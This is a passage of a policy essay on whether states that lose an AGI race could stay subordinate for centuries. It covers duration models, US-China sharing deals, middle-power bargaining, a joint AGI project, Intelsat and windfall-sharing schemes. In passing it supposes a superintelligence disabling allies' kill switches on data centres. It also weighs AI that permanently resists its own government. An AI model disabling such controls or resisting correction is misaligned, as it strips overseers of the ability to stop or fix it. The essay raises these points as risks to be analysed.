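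### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

MacAskill, of Forethought, uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for events that could have gone differently and whose effects last for a large part of civilisation's future. Forethought's argument therefore doesn't rely on those effects being perfectly permanent. He thinks about a third of the uncertainty about how good that future will be may be settled this century, mostly by things other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

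Death has usually limited how long a ruler's wishes lasted. Three Soviet leaders died within 28 months between 1982 and 1985, and their successor was Mikhail Gorbachev, who allowed Eastern Europe to leave Soviet control. AI-driven medicine might let rulers live indefinitely. A ruler could also train AI to imitate him closely and put copies of it in charge of the ministries and the army. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo with copies of himself.

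New generations might not bring change either. Most new minds would probably be AIs, whose makers would choose their preferences, and parents or governments might one day choose many of children's preferences too. A dictator with that power could make his subjects sincerely support him, so he would not need secret police. Even a well-meaning society could make its children so sure of its current morals that nobody would be left to notice the flaws in those morals.

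A government would not need any of these technologies at the start. It could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and that the chance halves in each later one. It then has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance instead stays at 10% in every period, the government will eventually lose power, but it still has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years because each is twice as long as the one before.

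How long subordination lasts also depends on whether the government keeps facing the same opponents. A ruler who solves one problem often creates another, for instance by building a surveillance agency strong enough to overthrow him. MacAskill admits he isn't confident such events will happen, and that even a world dictator could later choose to give up power. He thinks this choice is unlikely, because almost anyone with goals will find power useful for achieving them. A liberal government might think it reckless to risk fascists taking over later, and a fascist government would worry about liberals.

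### Catching up, unless the leader has taken space

Technological progress may have a limit. Tom Davidson argues in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world that the leading country would eventually reach that limit. It would then have nothing left to invent, and other countries could catch up by copying.

If the dominant state has 25% of the earth's land, sunlight and minerals but produces 90% of world output, it must be getting 27 times as much output from each unit of resources as everyone else. Once others have the same technology, that advantage disappears and the state's share of output falls towards 25%. How long this would take depends on how far away the limits are, which nobody knows.

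The leader could prevent this, without invading anyone or even restricting trade, by using its temporary advantage to take resources that nobody yet controls. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If the leader built solar collectors in space until it controlled 90% of the sun's output, it would keep about 90% of the economy even after everyone had the same technology. A country with 1% of the earth's sunlight and none from space would have less than a hundred-billionth of the total.

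Davidson leaves open whether a country could take much more of space than its share of the world economy. If a state with 60% of world output could take only 60% of the sun's energy, settling space would preserve its lead without extending it. Being first might let a country take more than its share, since whoever builds the first self-copying factories in orbit can use them to build the rest. Other countries would see the danger and could try to stop the leader while they were still strong enough. The leader might reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty on earth, and a government that accepted the promise would keep its territory but lose almost everything else. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it would offer little protection if nobody could enforce it.

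Settling other star systems could make the division even harder to reverse. MacAskill suggests that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled it first could keep it. Auctioning star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time, while giving them to the first to arrive would favour whoever had the best rockets. Settlement could begin soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy. His claim about defence is the most speculative part of the argument, because castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

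### What could still end it

MacAskill thinks the end of technological progress would remove a source of upheaval, so whoever is in power would stay there, but Davidson thinks it would let weaker countries catch up, which could bring back the rival powers that ended subordination before. Who is right depends on what the dominant state allows in the meantime. The late spread of technology will help other countries if they can build their own chips and weapons, but if the dominant state inspects every data centre, they may know how to build an equally capable AI and still be unable to do it.

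A dominant state could also break apart. Its president, parliament and generals may disagree about which of them an obedient AI should obey. In a struggle between them, each side would look for allies, as Rome did in 90 BC when it offered citizenship to Italians who had stayed loyal. Foreigners would gain from this only if they had something to offer, such as data centres on their territory. They could also end up with a different ruler and the same status, as the Egyptians did several times.

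People in the dominant state might change their minds about ruling others. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, which a dictator could avoid. A democracy with AGI would still have newspapers, churches and dissidents, and AI advisers might point out injustices that voters had overlooked. Citizens who lived for centuries might keep their old views, but they might also get to know the foreigners they ruled much better than any colonial voter did.

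The dominant state is most likely to release other countries voluntarily if it stops fearing them. If defence became much easier than attack, they could no longer threaten it, and it would have little reason to supervise them. The same conditions that protected its wealth could therefore lead it to give up political control.

All of this might happen faster than before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Second World War would last about seven months, and 30 new countries would become independent within a year as the European empires broke up. At that pace, a colony that waited 60 years for independence would have waited six.

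But they also explain why politics may not keep up with technology. People would still need time to think, learn and talk to each other, and elections would still happen on fixed dates. They compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The mismatch would help the ruler, because a government could order new surveillance software in an afternoon, while a protest movement has to build trust among thousands of people, which AI may not speed up much.

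### A simple model of duration

A small model can show how these effects combine. It uses the same exponential formula as the lifespans of empires, with *h* as the yearly chance that subordination ends:

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−h·t)

If subordination has a constant yearly chance *h* of ending, its mean duration is 1/*h* years, and its half-life, the time by which there is an even chance that it has ended, is 0.693/*h* years. A yearly chance of 0.5% is close to the historical average for the end of an empire. If revolt, cost, opposition at home, rival powers and the need for labour or soldiers each contribute 0.1 percentage points of that, and AGI removes all of them except opposition at home, the yearly chance falls by four fifths, to 0.1%.

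| Assumption | Yearly chance of ending | Mean duration | Half-life | Chance of lasting 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conditions | 0.5% | 200 years | 139 years | 69% |
| AGI removes four of the five causes | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 93% |
| The same, but all change is ten times faster | 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 47% |

Under these assumptions, faster political change more than offsets the loss of causes that would otherwise have ended subordination. Political change would have to become at least five times faster to offset that loss. If it became only twice as fast, subordination would last 500 years on average.

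It also matters how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose that change is ten times faster for one decade, then returns to its old speed because technology has reached its limits. The chance that subordination ends during that decade is about 10%, and its mean duration is about 914 years. The mean of 100 years requires change to stay ten times faster for as long as subordination lasts. The first decade would therefore be unusually important for people in losing states, but their subordination would probably outlast it.

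The model treats *h* as known, but nobody knows it. If it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the mean duration is halfway between 1,000 and 100 years, or 550. Calculating the mean from the average of the two chances would give only 182 years. Uncertainty makes the expected duration longer because the slow case adds so many years. If there is also some chance of true lock-in, in which *h* is zero, the mean becomes infinite and the half-life is more useful. With a 10% chance of lock-in and a 90% chance that *h* is 1%, the half-life is about 81 years.

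*h* would also change from year to year. It could be high at first, while the dominant state still needed human soldiers and its rivals still had weapons, and then fall as the ruler became more secure. The causes depend on one another, so removing one can weaken the rest. For example, a revolt may succeed only because a foreign power supports it or because voters at home refuse to pay for repression. In the model, subordination ends when a ruler falls, even if another takes its place.

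### Legal, political and economic inferiority

People in losing states would probably become equal in some respects sooner than in others. Legal inferiority could end soonest, because a dominant state could pass a law letting foreigners sue it in its own courts, which would cost a very rich state little. It might do so after a few decades simply because some judges and voters thought it was fair. But if the first constitution excluded foreigners and loyal AI enforced it exactly, legal inferiority could last as long as the constitution did.

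Political inferiority would probably last longer, because giving foreigners an equal vote would require the dominant state's citizens to give up far more than giving them access to its courts or even generous aid. The dominant state might restore another country's full control over its domestic affairs much earlier, as the western Allies did in West Germany, but keep decisions about AGI to itself. That country would no longer look like a client state, but it still couldn't influence the decisions that mattered most to its future.

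Economic inferiority could outlast both, because equal rights don't redistribute property. If a country won full equality with one-twentieth of the leader's income per person, and then grew one percentage point faster each year, it would need about 300 years to catch up. In a fully automated economy, where poor countries may no longer grow faster than rich ones, it might never catch up. If the leader had also taken most of the solar system's resources, copying the leader's technology would not close the gap. The country would need a share of those resources, which only their owners could give it.

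## Agreements and controls that could protect losing states

If two governments are racing to build AGI and neither knows which will win, both could gain by promising to share power afterwards, because either might lose. But the winner then has no reason to keep its promise, which is known as a commitment problem. The promise protects the loser only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that the winner cannot break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so.

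Middle powers that make the Vassal's Wager have a similar problem, because their patron may no longer need them once it has won. The table lists five ways to deal with these problems.

| Design | Who must agree | When it must be in place | What enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sharing deal between the United States and China | Both governments | While either could still win | Retaliation, or AI that both sides have inspected | One side gets far ahead in secret |
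| A ban on superintelligence | Every state able to build it | Before anyone builds it | Diplomacy, with force as a last resort | A hidden project, or a war over a suspected one |
| Chips in return for access to AI | The United States and its chip-making allies | While it still needs their chips | The threat to stop supplies or disable data centres | It stops needing them, or buys them off one by one |
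| AI that refuses to violate sovereignty | The state that builds the AI | Before the AI runs that state's army | The AI itself | The state retrains, replaces or destroys the AI |
| A joint AGI project | The United States and a group of allies | Before any one government has AGI | Votes, off switches and divided control of the model | The United States takes over the data centres on its soil |

### A certain fifth or a chance of everything

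MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, compare a guarantee of 20% of the world's power and resources with a 20% chance of getting all of them. Both give 20% on average, but the guarantee is more attractive to anyone for whom each extra unit is worth less than the last. A country uses its first fifth for food, energy and defence, and by the last fifth it is adding things it could do without.

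A concave utility function describes such preferences. A simple one takes the square root of a country's percentage share, *x*:

u(x) = √x

The guarantee is then worth √20, or about 4.5, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √100, or 2. A guaranteed 4% would also be worth 2, so a government with these preferences should accept any guaranteed share above 4% rather than race for everything.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through a similar example for the United States and China. In it, each country has 10 units of resources today, and the winner of the race will have 10,000 and the loser 1. Both governments value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would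 give each 5,000.

Under the same assumptions, if *p* is the American chance of winning, the race is worth 10,000^*p* units to the United States. It will refuse any deal that gives it less, so the minimum it will accept rises as it pulls ahead.

| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Most China could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
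| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |

An equal split is possible until the American chance of winning reaches about 92%. Rendall and colleagues think it is very hard to predict how AGI will affect international relations. That helps the prospects of a deal, since both sides want one only while the outcome is uncertain.

Overconfidence could prevent a deal even then. If each government thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 units, and there are only 10,000 to share. A leader who mainly wanted to outrank everyone else might also prefer the gamble.

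A bigger problem for most people is that such a deal would not include them. Portugal, for example, has no chance of winning the race, so neither superpower needs to insure itself against losing to Portugal. The United States and China could take 5,000 units each and leave nothing for the other 6.4 billion people. Those people would still have two powerful states to choose between, which is better than one, unless the two had also agreed on which countries each would control.

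### Making cheating unprofitable

No court can force the United States or China to keep an agreement, so Forethought considers several substitutes for the legal enforcement that companies rely on when they sign contracts.

The two countries could agree to grow at the same pace and punish each other for small violations. Suppose sharing gives each country a benefit of 5 a year. A country that cheats gets 10 in the first year and then, once the other side retaliates, 1 a year. Over ten years the honest country gets 50 and the cheat 19, so cheating leaves a country worse off. But if cheating won the whole world at once, the cheat would get 10 every year, 100 in total, and nobody would be left to punish it. The agreement works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single move can be decisive. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arms worked this way, with satellites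 and inspectors to check compliance. One of them limited missile defences so that each country stayed exposed to retaliation. Forethought worries that AI might make such agreements much harder, because a state could develop the decisive technology in secret.

AI might also let governments make new kinds of promises. Each government could install AI that would damage its own country's assets if the government broke the deal. Or the two governments could jointly build an AI-run army, stronger than either of their own, with orders to enforce the agreement. Until now, whoever captured such a force could have used it for their own ends. Forethought thinks that AI could in principle be tamper-proof, but the other side would still have to check that the system did what its makers claimed. For people in other countries, the army would be a world police force that their governments had no part in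 designing.

A modest agreement would cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But whichever country has grown stronger by the time of the new talks will get better terms, so a time limit may lead both countries to race for the stronger position. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

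States could instead try to stop anyone from winning. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers should threaten to sabotage any AI project that endangered them, to deter one another from seeking dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this promising because it could prevent a race altogether. But if sabotage failed, a state might have to fire missiles at a data centre and risk nuclear war. The paper therefore leaves open whether states should pursue deterrence in most circumstances.

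A treaty banning superintelligence could include a threat of force against states that try to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft that would let members take "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence. Narrow airstrikes would be a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. Similar treaties often leave such threats implicit, but this draft makes them explicit to deter governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them, and to limit misuse by defining when an attack is acceptable.

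While it lasted, a ban on developing AGI would protect people in states that would otherwise lose better than any promise from a winner, because no country would win. But few countries could carry out the airstrikes needed to enforce it, and in practice those countries would decide which data centres were a threat. A country such as Malawi would have to trust their judgement about its own data centres, and could do nothing about the data centres in the enforcing countries.

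### A plan for countries that cannot win

In a 2026 Forethought newsletter, Tom Davidson proposes a plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the democracies of the European Union. He imagines a future in which the United States produces 99% of world output. He doesn't think these countries can catch up by building their own frontier AI, but he thinks they have bargaining power because it isn't clear that the United States would beat China without them.

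Middle powers should help the United States and, in return, demand frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Success at this stage might be enough to keep them rich and strong if the owners of factories abroad, in Germany for example, kept much of the gain from AI.

Davidson suggests several ways to secure access:

- **Data centres.** Hosting them in exchange for guaranteed access, as Leicht also proposes, would give AI companies some bargaining power against their own government.
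- **Investment.** Once the leading AI companies sell shares to the public, governments could invest billions or even trillions in them in return for guarantees.
- **Heavy use.** The more AI a country buys, the more revenue the companies lose by cutting it off.
- **Support abroad.** An ally that backs American foreign policy gives Washington a reason to keep it strong.

Most of these agreements and controls are weaker than they look. A company's guarantee offers little protection if its government can overrule it, as the export order of June 2026 showed. A country that relies heavily on the company's AI would also be harmed more by losing access. The chip supply chain could give losing states real leverage, because the United States cannot yet replace the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make the best chips.

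To use that leverage, the middle powers need another customer. Davidson wants them to build a relationship with China and be willing to sell it the chips and equipment if Washington refuses them access. He admits this is far outside what governments will discuss today. Washington could respond by withdrawing its military protection, which South Korea and Taiwan would struggle without. It could also divide the group. A reader of the newsletter asked whether the middle powers would stay together or make separate deals with the United States. A generous deal with the Netherlands alone would leave the others with much less leverage.

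Another weakness of a chip embargo is that it takes effect slowly, because it stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, entirely through imports, an embargo would leave the United States with 29% less than it had planned after six months and 75% less after two years. The embargo would therefore come too late if superintelligence were six months away.

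Davidson proposes that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and mentions a variant in which the data centres are somewhere easy to attack, such as space. Allies would use the switches only after losing access, when they had less left to lose, so the threat would be fairly believable. But the United States would have to give foreigners this power over some of its most valuable machines, and would be tempted to build secret data centres without switches. A false alarm could also lead allies to destroy the machines, and a superintelligence might disable the switches before allies could use them.

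Davidson, who is British and admits that he is biased, also asks whether keeping middle powers strong would be good for the world. More strong countries could mean more wars, more reckless competition and more places where somebody could make a biological weapon. Alarmed governments might also speed up the race. But a failure of American democracy would no longer be a failure for everyone, and the allies would have a strong interest in preventing it. They would also want several American companies to keep competing for their business.

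### AI that refuses to violate sovereignty

If the United States pulls far ahead anyway, Davidson wants middle powers to ask for a pause in AI development. Since the United States may refuse, and a pause would not last forever, he also wants them to demand that any superintelligence it builds refuse to attack other countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. It would give up an option it may not want to use, and in return other countries would cooperate economically and not attack its data centres.

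Developers already train models to refuse some requests. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. The proposal builds on law-following AI, the subject of a report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if inspectors could confirm that a country's AI followed a published set of rules, other countries would have a better idea of how dangerous it was.

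If a president ordered such an AI to shut down Portugal's power grid, the AI would compare the order with the treaty and refuse. If he told it to let Portugal's AI contract expire, it would probably obey, because a state does not usually violate another's sovereignty by declining to sell to it. Yet threatening not to renew the contract might be enough to make Portugal do what he wanted. A treaty that protected client states from this kind of pressure would have to define it in advance, and the dominant state would resist a broad definition.

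Davidson's main objection to his own idea is that a truly binding version requires the United States to be unable to attack. The country could get around such a restriction by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or bombing the data centre. If each of these five routes independently had a 90% chance of being closed, the chance that all were closed would be only 59%. Closing them all would require an AI that could permanently resist its own government, so people would be handing political and military power to a machine and could never take it back. He expects many Americans to find this insane. If the AI turned out to have a flaw, nobody could correct it.

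It would also be very hard to verify, because foreign inspectors would have to judge whether any group of people, helped by other AIs, could overpower the AI. Checking how the developer had trained it would not be enough. Davidson compares the inspectors' task to predicting who would win a civil war.

Davidson thinks the realistic path is gradual, with the United States handing over more and more control without any clear point of no return. This would give other countries weaker protection, but it could still be useful. A government that wanted to invade would have to retrain or replace thousands of military systems, which would take time and might alert its own citizens and foreigners. The AI would then partly restrain the government, as soldiers do when they refuse to shoot. Davidson advises middle powers to start now, while they have the most leverage, by asking to see the rules for powerful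 AI used by the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

All this protects states, and only indirectly the people in them. No foreign army could threaten the hypothetical nurse's parliament, but she would still have no vote on AGI and no legal claim to the payments her country relies on. A person living under a dictator might gain nothing, since the same rule would stop the AI from helping to remove the dictator. Davidson suggests that developers could also train the superintelligence to ensure that middle powers keep equal access to frontier AI. That might stop those countries from falling behind economically, but the United States would be giving up much more.

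### A project under several governments

Another approach is to prevent any single government from controlling AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project of the United States and some of its allies, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI. The note is tentative, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the research behind it as work in progress that the researchers don't plan to continue. But the note includes a draft treaty that sets out who would control what.

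The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. The plan leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project without its approval.

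Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include the basic rules that the AI follows, when to release it, and changes to the treaty.

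With nine founders, any four could block a major decision. The two-thirds voting rule might not constrain the United States, depending on which shares carry votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15 percentage points from others to reach two thirds. But if only the founders held voting shares and only those shares were counted, it would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could reach two thirds alone. The only check would then be the requirement for the founders' consent, which the draft treaty doesn't mention.

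The plan also relies on physical controls. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If it proves technically possible, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model, and the project could decrypt the model only if two thirds of the founders agreed. These controls would be hardest to maintain once the AI was running, because under current methods a computer has to decrypt a model to use it. Whoever controlled the building where the computer was housed could try to copy the model then.

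Forethought favours fixed, weighted votes for two reasons. Equal votes for every country would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Equal votes for every person would reward whichever country increased its population fastest, perhaps by creating digital citizens. But fixed votes may become very unfair as populations change.

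It prefers democracies partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of all respondents thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Even 31% is high enough that a coalition of democracies would also need protection against a member that stopped being a democracy.

The United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chips or close their markets. But a project with nine governments would probably be slower than an American one and its secrets harder to keep. Forethought thinks the United States would accept far greater sacrifices if its leaders expected AI to improve explosively, but doubts that most of them will.

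The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The argument for waiting is that people will be better at designing a world government once they understand AGI and can use its advice. The danger is that by then the United States may be strong enough to dictate the terms.

### What happened to Intelsat

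Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to work with other countries mainly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in poor countries. The US government also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries.

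In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement on Intelsat, a satellite communications organization. Votes depended on expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Long-distance calls to Puerto Rico and Guam counted towards this share, so people who could not vote for president added to the American vote. Important decisions needed American consent plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

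The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. The American company that had managed the satellites lost that role after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Under Intelsat, a dominant country gave up control on schedule, but its reasons for doing so may not apply to AGI. Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States was willing to trade later influence for a quick start and control over the early decisions. With AGI its lead might grow, and Forethought accepts that it would then be less willing to make that trade. The United States also needed other countries to provide or permit ground stations, whereas a state with superintelligence might need nothing from them.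 And no member could have used communications satellites to conquer the others, so Intelsat never had to restrain a member with that power. Forethought leaves open whether any mechanism could.

The Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese have a great deal to offer the American chip industry, whereas the Europeans had no satellite technology that the United States needed in 1964. This stronger bargaining position might get today's allies better terms than the Europeans got, although it might also make the talks slower.

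Intelsat was set up quickly by diplomatic standards, but the interim agreement still came two years after the American law that began the process, and the permanent one took almost nine more years. Another Forethought proposal would have the United States pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reached certain abilities, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month would be too short for this unless governments had settled most of the terms beforehand.

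### What excluded countries would get

The nine founding countries of the AGI project have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the rest of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to have any international control. Other countries could buy shares and votes, which would help rich countries such as Norway or Singapore more than poor ones such as Malawi.

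Countries that stayed outside the project could be in good standing if they didn't train advanced models without permission or attack members. They would get access to some of the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a share of the income. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Malawi would qualify easily, because it has no frontier AI programme to give up. China would have to stop training its best models or lose all AI-related trade, which might drive it to race harder or to attack the project.

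Malawi's good standing would depend on a vote of the members. Even if the shares set aside for all countries came with votes, Malawi would have only about 0.04% of them. If the United States broke its promise and threatened Malawi, enforcement would count as a major decision and need two thirds of the votes. All the other countries together would have at most 48%, so they could not punish the United States without its consent. Its allies might still use their kill switches, but only if they were willing to risk their own access to AGI to protect Malawi.

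Poor countries had a similar position in Intelsat at the start. Within a month of passing its satellite law in 1962, the United States had decided to keep them and the United Nations out of the talks, because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Poor countries still benefited from the system. The United States pushed for satellites that worked with cheaper ground stations, and many poor countries later joined. When competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. But rich members gradually lost interest in supporting the system, especially after the Cold War ended and the United States no longer needed to win over poor countries. In 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

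## Ways to give foreign populations a share of the gains

A person in a losing state might receive $1,000 a year of the gains from AI as a gift, which the giver could stop at any time. She might instead receive it under a contract, or because she or her government owns property such as shares. Or she might have a political right, meaning a vote in the institution that decides who gets what. She could spend the money the same way in each case, but her options would be very different if the payer wanted to stop.

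There are at least two arguments that foreigners are owed a share. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that AI gets its abilities from data that people took centuries to produce, so sharing the profits compensates them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the argument that everyone bears some of the risk of AI development and should therefore share the benefits. Both arguments apply as much to foreigners as to citizens of the country that controls AGI, but neither gives foreigners a legal claim against anyone.

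### A pledge to share extreme profits

AI companies could promise to give money away before they have it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that companies sign a binding pledge to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The share depends on how large the profit is compared with the output of the whole world:

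| Part of the company's yearly profit, measured against world output | Share of that part it must donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The percentages work like income tax brackets. In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. If the world has 10 billion people by then, that is about $49 per person.

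Under the scale, a company would owe very little at lower profits. World output is now about $115 trillion, so a company would start to owe money at a profit of about $115 billion a year. At ten times that profit, it would owe only about $10 billion, or a little over $1 for each person alive.

A company might sign the clause because it thinks it will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060, and put the expected cost to a company in 2019 at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. They expect American courts to allow the pledge, because courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company makes it. But a company with a 20% chance of owing that much would face twenty times the expected cost, so signing becomes harder as large profits become more likely.

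No leading AI company is known to have signed the pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, has proposed a "Windfall Trust" that would collect such pledges in a fund belonging to everyone on earth.

Anthropic's recent plan comes closest to adoption. Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report that on 18 October 2026 the company said it would put 5% of its shares into a new public benefit fund if stockholders agreed. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. If each rise is measured from the last one, a tenfold increase in value would include five, which could bring the fund to 15%. With earlier pledges by founders and staff, about 20% of the shares would go to public purposes.

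For foreigners, the plan is still a gift, since Anthropic would own the fund and its board could decline to enlarge it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* quotes the company as considering "direct distributions to specific populations", but those populations could be American workers who had lost their jobs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. Elon Musk has been clearer about who would benefit from his own plan. He intends to give one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", according to Mint's *Safety net cue*.

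### Buying shares in the winner

Foreigners could instead own part of the companies that build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people, pension funds and governments anywhere buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it or tax it punitively. In his preamble to version 1.11 (August 2025), Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", and anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. He adds that he does not hold the proposal with great conviction.

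Bostrom argues that his proposal would be fairer than nationalisation. If the United States took over AGI and shared it equally among its citizens, about 96% of the world's people would own nothing. The Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96, compared with his rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide today. But the poorer half of humanity would own almost nothing under either arrangement. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could hold shares for them.

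Votes could be distributed more unequally than profits. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000, but all three earn the same profit per share. If 90% of the shares are class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the class A owners get 90% of the profit and about 8% of the votes, while the class C owners get 1% of the profit and about 85% of the votes. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the other classes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Bostrom adds that the United States could offer class C shares to countries that join its restrictions on chip exports, so a country might have to follow American policy to get substantial voting power in the company.

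Suppose that a country of 50 million people has a fund that owns 1% of the dominant AI company, and that the fund passes on everything it receives. Each resident would get the following amount a year:

| | Company earns $200 billion a year | Company earns $5 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| It pays out all its profit | $40 | $1,000 |
| It pays out half and reinvests the rest | $20 | $500 |
| It pays out half, and new shares have halved the fund's stake | $10 | $250 |

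A 1% stake would cost $50 billion if investors valued the company at 25 times its lower profit. For South Korea or Kenya, which each have a little over 50 million people, that is about $1,000 per resident, or less than 3% of a year's income per person in South Korea but over 40% in Kenya. If the company's profit then rose to $5 trillion, South Koreans could earn back the full price every year. They would also have to pick the right company or spread their money across all the likely winners.

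Some rich countries are already buying shares in companies that could gain from AI. The state investors of Singapore and Qatar both invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and Norway's state fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares for fewer than six million people. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund for citizens, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. The government has not explained how it would pay for one. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* suggests that Britain could build a fund without buying everything at market price by taking a stake or royalty when public data, money or infrastructure helps a company succeed.

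The United States might create a much larger fund, which could make foreign funds poorer. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to own half of the major AI companies, a portfolio worth $7 trillion (Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). Most Americans support making the companies hand over half their stock (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). If the companies did this by issuing new shares, every existing stake would shrink by half, as in the last row of the table. Foreign shareholders would keep their shares but lose half their income from the companies.

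If hardware eventually earns nearly all the income, a fund that owned only AI developers might miss most of it, so the fund would need to own data centres and robots too. Growiec and colleagues favour policies such as universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to part of the income from capital. Payments rise automatically as the capital grows, whereas a government has to keep raising a cash benefit for it to keep pace.

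Growiec and colleagues add that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these rights. Russia's experience supports this restriction. From 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many poor people quickly sold theirs for very little. One scheme that Growiec and colleagues review would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A losing state could use this rule to demand shares from foreign AI companies that wanted to sell there, unless its trade agreements forbade it.

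### Guaranteed computing power

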